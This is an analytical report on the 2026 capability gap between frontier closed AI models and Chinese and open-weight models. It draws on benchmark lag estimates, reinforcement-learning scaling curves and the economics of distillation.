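*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines when competition itself would bring developers closer together. In its model, each developer divides its investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding, and tries to win as many comparisons with its rivals as it can, after allowing for the cost.

Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee convergence. If capability rises with the logarithm of total investment, a leader that has always invested twice as much as the follower stays ahead by the same amount.

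Raman and colleagues therefore add a catch-up condition, which requires developers' improvements to be concentrated where they trail and to be large enough in proportion to the gaps. In the proof, no developer spends more in a round than winning is worth, so spending per round is limited. As returns fall towards zero, this limited spending produces ever smaller improvements. The gaps must then shrink too, or the improvements would be too small to satisfy the condition.

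The catch-up condition comes close to assuming the result. Raman and colleagues show that the condition can follow from more basic assumptions. The most important is that a developer trailing in some ability can still improve it fast enough relative to the size of its gap. This fails if the developer is far behind and further investment barely helps, as might happen if it lacks the necessary private data. Gaps can also persist if developers' total investments diverge or if one has lastingly better methods. The assumption that spending is limited is also weak, since leading AI companies have greatly increased their budgets as the potential rewards have grown.

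If judges can distinguish sharply between nearly equal models, developers' investments may never settle. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers and no diminishing returns, in which at least one always gains by changing its investment. When the two are level, each gains by investing slightly more. When only one has invested, the other gains by investing twice as much.

The field has become more crowded on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, while the gaps to the 20th and 50th fell by 61% and 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the crowding does not come only from leading developers releasing more models.

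Among 12 developers with enough releases to study, those that trailed the best rival by an extra 10 points in a category improved by about 4.8 points more with their next flagship model. Random errors in the ratings could create a similar pattern, but by one estimate they would account for only about 1 point. The extra improvement came mainly in categories where a developer's own previous model was weak, and a stronger rival did not predict a better next model.

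This is good evidence that followers have caught up in users' preferences, but weaker evidence that competition or diminishing returns caused it. Raman and colleagues make no causal claim. Elo ratings have no ceiling, so the scale itself does not force them together. Followers may have kept pace in effective compute, or users may have stopped noticing differences between good answers. Developers' models also still differed in their strengths. For example, Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics.

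### How long convergence can take

A proof that a gap eventually closes does not show when it will close. Fogelson and colleagues find that the gap on meek measures still closes if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but it takes longer. It also closes if leaders keep many of their algorithms secret, as long as followers' effective compute continues to grow exponentially.

The delay can be long. In the METR example, the leader reaches 90% success on the one-hour task about four years after GPT-4, and the follower after seven and a half. If the follower benefited from better hardware but not better algorithms, it would need about 32 years.

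A few years of data also cannot show that a measure has no ceiling. Elo has no built-in limit, but Fogelson and colleagues cite board-game experiments in which it eventually levelled off as programs used more inference compute. Time horizons have also shown sharply diminishing returns to extra inference so far, so a leader that spends more on running its models may not keep the advantage that the training trend suggests.

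## How far behind the frontier are Chinese and open-weight developers?

Most estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The estimates vary because researchers use different tests and measure the lag in different ways. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

### Epoch AI's estimates

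In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and open-weight scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2023. Open models reached each level an average of 3.5 months after closed ones, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. On any given date they were about 7 points behind, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in mid-2024, but DeepSeek-V2 had taken about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

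Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. This time it took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The two studies are only weak evidence that open models had fallen further behind, because the change of method makes them hard to compare and four months is within the earlier interval.

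Epoch AI said when it launched the index that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a model with an 8-point lead can complete tasks about three times as long.

Epoch AI's four-month lag is shorter than its 8-point gap implies, mainly because it allows for uncertainty when it measures time but not when it measures points. At 15 points a year, the frontier takes more than six months to gain 8 points. To measure the lag, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats the earlier leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if its best-estimate score is still lower. When Epoch AI required a higher best estimate, the average lag rose to six months. That is equivalent to 7.5 points at 15 points a year, close to the measured gap.

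The averages also hide how the gap rises and falls with each release. In Epoch AI's data, the gap was 6 points when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January. It reached 9.5 in March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 brought it back to 6 in April, and GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to almost 8 three days later.

### Private tests show a larger gap

Anyone can find the questions in a public benchmark, so developers may train on them, deliberately or not. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 suggests that this makes open models look much closer to the frontier than they are. They were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

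The comparison set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later.

This method tends to give longer lags than Epoch AI's. A strong new model can cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long ago, and each can count as a separate lag. Kimi K2.5, for example, produced a lag of about ten months, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier when it came out.

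The difference between public and private tests is more informative because the method is the same for both. But secrecy may not explain all of the difference, because all three tests classed as reasoning tests are private, and open models may be weaker at reasoning.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar contrast within a single model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability:

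p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 15 benchmarks, using a formula in which a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The individual scores, in percent, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
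|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics, public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The four models score nearly the same on mathematics, but the best American model scores almost twice as high as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on PortBench, CAISI's private coding test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The gap doesn't prove that Z.ai tuned its model to public benchmarks, because PortBench is also harder than the public tests, which gives stronger models more room to pull ahead.

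GLM-5.2 looks much closer to the frontier on other measures. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matches it with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives a lag of 3.4 months.

### From Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5.2

In late April 2026, the best open models scored 54 on that index, while the leader, GPT-5.5, scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

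Claims that Chinese and open-weight developers had caught up with the frontier grew more common in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described it as only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three days after K3's release, Alibaba previewed a model that it ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable. In August, The Next Web went further with the headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

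In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi was more cautious, putting the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Its published results came from running it at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than its American rivals used in similar tests. Some of the improvement came from its size of 2.8 trillion parameters, and thezvi expected it to be a while before Moonshot could make such a jump again. He judged it closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining.

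In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at about 4.4 months by fitting a trend to METR's time horizons. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model was three points behind the leader. Tom's Hardware reported these figures in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and noted that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer had described the report as partly advocacy.

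By late November, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the lag could grow to nine months, citing tighter chip controls and stronger defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

The three-point gap in September and the 18-point gap in November come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index, 4.1.1 and 5.0.1. Both versions have nine tests, but at least eight of those in the newer version are new or revised. GPQA Diamond, on which GLM-5.2 was close to the American models, was dropped. A harder set of tests can widen the gap in points even if no model has changed.

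*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) avoids this problem by using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

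Kimi K3.1 Pro could be about two months behind at release and 18 points behind a few weeks later, because anything the leader gains after first reaching Kimi's level adds to the gap in points but not to Raschka's lag.

The nine-month figure is a projection of how far behind Chinese developers could fall if defences against distillation slow them further, and Tom's Hardware gives no method for it. The article also presents an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that figure as a lag in cyber capabilities only.

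Even so, the new index accounts for only part of the November gap. On the fixed scale, Anthropic's models rose 14 points between June and September, from about 323 to 337, and another 31 points by early December, to 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337, would need to gain the same 31 points to match Fable 5.2. That would take open developers about six months at Anthropic's summer pace, or about three at its autumn pace. A nine-month delay is possible, but only if open developers improve more slowly than Anthropic did even in the summer.

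Raschka's two months is also unusually favourable because it measures the lag on the day of release. Suppose a new open leader appeared every four months and was always 64 days behind at release. Its lag would then grow by a day each day until the next release, and the average over all days would be about four months, the same as Epoch AI's average for early 2026.

### Sources of error

Saturated tests make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Once several models score 95% or more, as in CAISI's mathematics tests, the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise.

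Replacing the tests regularly solves this but makes the gap harder to track over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that keeping the same tests is also a problem, because every benchmark is a product of its era and judging all models by a single set is a mistake.

Different measures of the gap can even show opposite trends. On yaroslavvb's tracker, the gap was widest in December 2024, at almost ten months for DeepSeek-V3, and later shrank to 2–3.5 months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and then grew. R1 came out less than a month after V3, so the apparent trend depends heavily on which of the two is the starting point.

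Developers can also raise their scores by tuning models to popular tests. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. Even the choice of prompt can affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI did not use the prompt that Z.ai recommended.

Poor hosting, by contrast, makes the gap look too large, especially on private tests. Researchers with private tests often avoid Chinese developers' own services and run the models through outside companies that promise not to keep the questions. If one of these companies sets up a model badly, the model's scores fall. CAISI dealt with this by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running the model on its own servers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly.

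Public comparisons miss part of the leaders' advantage because they leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results, and notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Followers can also have a model before they publish its weights. People could use Kimi K3 from 16 July, but Moonshot planned to publish the weights only later that month. Measuring the lag by when the weights are published is right for someone who wants to download the model, but it slightly overstates how far behind Moonshot is as a developer.

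Most of these errors make the gap look too small, so six months is a better guess for mid-2026 than three or four. CAISI's comparison and Epoch AI's stricter rule both give six months, which is also thezvi's median guess for Kimi K3. The eight to ten months found on private tests may be closer to the truth for some difficult work, though that method produces longer lags by design.

### China, open models and the leading American developers

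In 2026 the gap between open and closed models is nearly the same size as the gap between Chinese and US models, because the best open models are Chinese and China's closed models are not clearly better. In Epoch AI's data for May, Alibaba's best model scored 150.2, slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

| Developer | Country | Model | Open weights | ECI score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
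| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | No | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | No | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | Yes | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
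| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |

The gap between countries has not always matched the gap between open and closed models. Before Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Chinese open models were noticeably further behind than open models in general. If Alibaba or another Chinese developer kept a much stronger model closed, the gap between countries would shrink while the gap between open and closed models stayed the same.

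American open models are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones. In December 2026 Raschka found that the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, matched the level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A buyer who needs an American open-weight model therefore has to accept being about three months further behind.

France's main developer, Mistral, is also well behind. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, as listed by Raschka, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

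The leading American developers were much closer to each other in May. About 4 points separated OpenAI from Meta, or roughly three and a half months of progress at 15 points a year, and the intervals for all four developers overlap. The lead also changed often. Google led in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February, and OpenAI again in March.

This rotation makes each developer look worse against "the frontier", which is always the best model from any of them. In May, Anthropic was about 3 points behind the frontier, and the best Chinese model was less than 5 points behind Anthropic. By late November Anthropic led, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all still scored above the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index.

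## Did followers catch up because pretraining flattened or because reasoning training was cheap at first?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. It is still the best-known case of a follower catching a leader, partly because DeepSeek seemed to have done it cheaply. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the company had reported training a GPT-4-level model for $5.6 million, and technology shares plunged.

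Followers may have caught up because leaders were gaining little from further pretraining, which let followers reach the same level. Or reasoning training may have been so new that any developer with a good pretrained model could make large gains on a small budget. Gaps between developers should stay small if the first explanation is right, but reopen as reasoning training becomes expensive if the second is.

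### What DeepSeek spent on V3 and R1

The $5.6 million is the reported cost of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs and finished pretraining in less than two months.

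This figure covers only chip time, so it excludes salaries, and the report acknowledges that it also leaves out earlier research and trial runs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. That is about 24 times as many chips as it used for V3. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American developers.

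DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost only in September 2025, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The paper's supplement gives a total of 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. Most of this, 101,000 hours, went into R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1 itself took 41,000 hours, and creating example answers for it took 5,000. The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a smaller model.

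Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 comes on top of the cost of V3. It adds only about 5% to that cost. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an earlier, higher outside estimate of around $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning.

R1 appeared a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and about five weeks after the December version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. According to the V3 report, V3's post-training used the outputs of an R1-series model, so DeepSeek had a working reasoning model by December 2024 and may have been even closer behind OpenAI than the release dates suggest.

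| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software, %) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek produced these results itself, except for o1's scores, which it took from OpenAI's reports. R1 matched o1 on tasks where reasoning training helps most but remained far behind on factual knowledge.

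### Two explanations for the catch-up

The plateau explanation starts with the leaders' slow progress in pretraining after GPT-4. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. If leaders gained little from going further, a follower could come close to them by reaching roughly GPT-4's level.

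Amodei offered the new-method explanation in January 2025, a week after R1's release. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was at the start of its scaling curve, where spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Because all developers were still spending little on it, several companies could produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained one. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly, because companies were already working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

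Amodei thought V3 fit the existing trend in training costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also estimated that V3 was worse than the leading American models of the previous year by the equivalent of a twofold difference in cost. V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller drop than the trend would imply.

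Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, so he has two reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But the costs DeepSeek later published support his claim that producing R1 from V3 was very cheap.

### Why the first steps were cheap

DeepSeek's method has a model write a group of answers to the same problem. For mathematics and programming, software checks each answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the code. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, for example, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods usually train a second model of similar size to judge each answer as it is being written. DeepSeek's method doesn't need that model, which saves computation.

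If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a strong pretrained model. According to the supplement to the R1 paper, V3 could propose plausible solutions because its pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

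A developer that has already paid for pretraining can increase reinforcement learning a great deal before its total costs rise much. If r is reinforcement learning compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by:

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
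|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. That training cost $202,000. Ten times as much would have cost about $2 million, less than half the cost of V3. A hundred times as much would have cost about $20 million, nearly four times the cost of V3, and a thousand times as much would have cost about $200 million, which is within the range where Amodei expected the crossover to end.

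Reinforcement learning stops being cheap relative to pretraining sooner for a follower than for a leader, because the follower has a smaller pretraining budget. A developer that spends $50 million on pretraining can add $20 million of reinforcement learning and raise its total training spending by 40%. The same addition would have more than quadrupled DeepSeek's total in early 2025.

Like DeepSeek, the Chinese follower MiniMax got through this stage cheaply. It trained its reasoning model M1 with three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost as $0.53 million.

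### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large systematic study of how results improve with reinforcement learning compute, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute, C, grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

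On an S-shaped curve, the value of a lead depends on how far along the curve the leader is. Suppose B is 1 and a follower always has a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning compute. When the leader has used a tenth of C_mid, its advantage is 8% of the total possible gain. The advantage rises to 52% at about three times C_mid and falls back to 8% at a hundred times. Even if Amodei was right that the gap would reopen, it could close again as reasoning training neared its ceiling.

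But the ceiling applies only to one model, one set of training problems and one method. A larger model had a higher ceiling in the study. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which more compute could not have done with the old method. Methods that looked better with little compute were sometimes worse with a lot, which gives an advantage to developers that can afford big experiments. Even so, a MiniMax paper introduced both the precision fix and the main training formula in the study's best recipe. When followers publish such methods, secrecy at the leading developers matters less.

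Most developers may not have reached the ceiling at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond the reach of most runs with limited compute. It cites several 2026 studies that use a simpler formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R = R₀ + k × log(C / C_ref)

Here k sets the size of the gain and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Both formulas fit the data very well, but in the paper's tests their predictions were highly reliable only for mathematics and average scores, and only up to twice the compute used for fitting. Predictions for coding and planning were more erratic. The formulas are therefore little help to a developer deciding whether to use a hundred times more compute.

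OpenAI's own charts cover a wider range. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) reads one for o1 as showing that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase. Both show a gain of roughly 16 percentage points per tenfold increase.

Ord argues that these gains were cheap only because reinforcement learning started from a small base. In his illustration, it grew from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute between o1 and o3, which added less than a tenth to total training costs. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected that the other leading developers could afford one more tenfold increase, after which further growth would no longer be cheap.

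In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gave a similar timeline. If the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it might match the largest total training budgets within a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the same rate as training compute overall.

### What each explanation predicts

If the plateau explanation is right, the gap in scores between leaders and followers should close once leaders reach the flat part of the curve, and then stay small. Extra compute would help the leaders little, so progress at the frontier should slow. Followers should also come close on tests of general knowledge, which models acquire mainly in pretraining.

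The new-method explanation predicts a cycle. With the simpler formula, the gap from reinforcement learning is:

gap = k × log(leader's compute / follower's compute)

When reasoning training costs a million dollars, a follower can spend as much on it as the leader does, so there is no gap between them. Once it takes up most of each developer's budget, the ratio of the leader's spending on it to the follower's approaches the ratio of their total budgets. By Ord's reading of the charts, a leader with ten times the follower's budget would then score about 16 points higher on AIME, until both neared 100%.

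The lag should also grow when compute growth slows. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is behind by however long its own compute takes to grow tenfold. That lag is four months if compute grows tenfold every four months, but 20 months if growth slows to fourfold a year for everyone. Better methods would shorten the 20 months to about 11 if they made each operation three times as productive every year. A follower could therefore stay close during the boom in reasoning training even with far less compute, and fall behind only when the boom slowed.

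### The record from 2023 to 2026

Some of the catch-up happened before reasoning models existed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in mid-2024, which Amodei's explanation cannot account for. The best evidence for a plateau is that the frontier barely moved between March 2023 and April 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 with only about 30% more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Progress may have paused because leaders were not training much larger models, rather than because larger models would not have helped.

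The months around R1 fit the new-method explanation much better. OpenAI pulled ahead with o1, and on yaroslavvb's tracker DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024. R1 closed most of that gap within weeks.

R1's scores are also evidence against a general plateau in pretraining. Such a plateau would have brought DeepSeek close to OpenAI in factual knowledge too, yet R1 was 17 points behind o1 on SimpleQA. V3 had already been 13 points behind GPT-4o, the pretrained model o1 was built on. The difference partly reflects the choice of training text, since V3 beat GPT-4o by 9 points on a Chinese version of the test. A frontier model can also score low on the English version, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with 28.4.

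After January 2025, Amodei's prediction came true more slowly than he expected, if at all. Reasoning training grew enormously. Estimates disagree on whether open models fell further behind as it grew, but the gap was still only about four to six months in the first half of 2026.

Followers may have caught up partly because reasoning training grew so rapidly that even a large shortfall in compute put them only a few months behind. They can also make up for weaker training with longer answers. Ord estimates that using about three times as many tokens gives the same improvement as ten times as much reinforcement learning, though Epoch AI considers the data behind such comparisons thin. Kimi K3 typically used far more tokens than its American rivals in similar tests. Those extra tokens could have raised its scores enough to make up for a sizable shortfall in training, in which case its users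 would pay for the shortfall through longer, more expensive answers.

Spending heavily on reinforcement learning did not guarantee a lead either. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within about a month and used far less training compute.

By autumn 2026 the conditions for a wider gap were in place, with post-training projected to take up most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. Anthropic then pulled well ahead of the best Chinese model, as Amodei had predicted almost two years earlier. But this evidence comes from one autumn and one leading company, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only about two months behind when it was released.

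Reasoning training may not have caused the wider gap. When Kimi K3 came out, thezvi judged Moonshot closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining. If he was right, reasoning training was not where Moonshot was furthest behind. That would also count against the plateau explanation, because the leaders would still have had a meaningful advantage in pretraining.

### Chips, copying and changed tests

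Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best American chips, so a gap that reopens in 2026 may reflect tighter export controls as well as the rising cost of reasoning training. The two causes are hard to separate because both leave followers with less compute than leaders. Either one counts against a strong version of the plateau explanation, because a shortage of compute would not hold followers back much if extra compute no longer improved models much.

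Developers outside China offer a rough comparison. Meta has far more money and chips than most followers, and in May 2026 its best model was close to OpenAI's. But Mistral, which can buy American chips, is much further behind the frontier than Moonshot, so access to chips isn't enough to catch up.

Copying could produce the same pattern as a new method that starts out cheap. If followers learn from leaders' outputs, they catch up quickly when those outputs are easy to collect and fall behind when leaders restrict access. Before R1, OpenAI had limited what others could learn from o1 by showing users its final answers but not its full reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them on purpose.

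Changes to the tests explain only part of the wider gap in autumn 2026, because Anthropic also extended its lead on Artificial Analysis's fixed scale. Comparing how much reinforcement learning compute leaders and followers used would be a better way to check the two explanations, but developers often keep those figures confidential.

### Both explanations can be true

The two explanations concern different stages of training, and a follower needs both stages to go well. DeepSeek's R1 depended on a pretrained model that had cost about twenty times as much as its reasoning training. DeepSeek could build such a model because progress at the frontier was slow and training costs were falling. A cheap new method then raised the model's reasoning to o1's level.

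The new-method explanation is more convincing for R1's timing and uneven scores. The plateau explanation works better for the period before o1, although falling costs could account for much of that catch-up without any plateau. Neither explains why followers stayed about four to six months behind for so long after R1, while the frontier was speeding up.

The results of the next few years may not clearly show which explanation is right. If reasoning training nears its own limit, followers would narrow the gap again and scores would seem to plateau, even if pretraining were still improving. A leader that found another new method would then move ahead, and followers could copy that method cheaply for a while.

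## How much of the catch-up comes from copying the leaders?

Followers can read leaders' papers, download their open models, hire their staff or train on their models' answers. Leaders can learn from followers in most of the same ways, so copying narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying can make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute. This question is practical because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

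### How a leader's work spreads

Anyone can use published papers and open weights. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method, so its richer rivals could adopt it too. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, and they move both to and from the leading developers. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably have the best people, partly because they pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

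Knowing that something is possible also helps developers catch up. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Followers still have to work out the details. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and they would hardly need to if they could copy finished methods. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

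Suppliers provide another route to catching up, and this one does favour followers. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) describes how a few American developers pay very high prices for new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Followers, many of them Chinese, buy these environments later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook this.

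### What distillation saves and what it cannot transfer

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. Leading developers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

Distillation saves compute because the student model doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. It can learn from a teacher model's worked solution even when all its own attempts at a problem fail. The developer also pays for each answer only once and can reuse it, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters (NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

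The dataset can be small. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The student must be pretrained first, which takes additional compute.

The student must also be large enough. Epoch AI lists percentage scores for R1 and for four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on its answers:

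| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

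The smallest student scores 86% as high as R1 on the easier mathematics test but less than half as high on science. A developer that distills for one skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a model as broadly capable as the teacher. Distilled models may also look better on popular benchmarks than they are in general use. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse at recalling facts.

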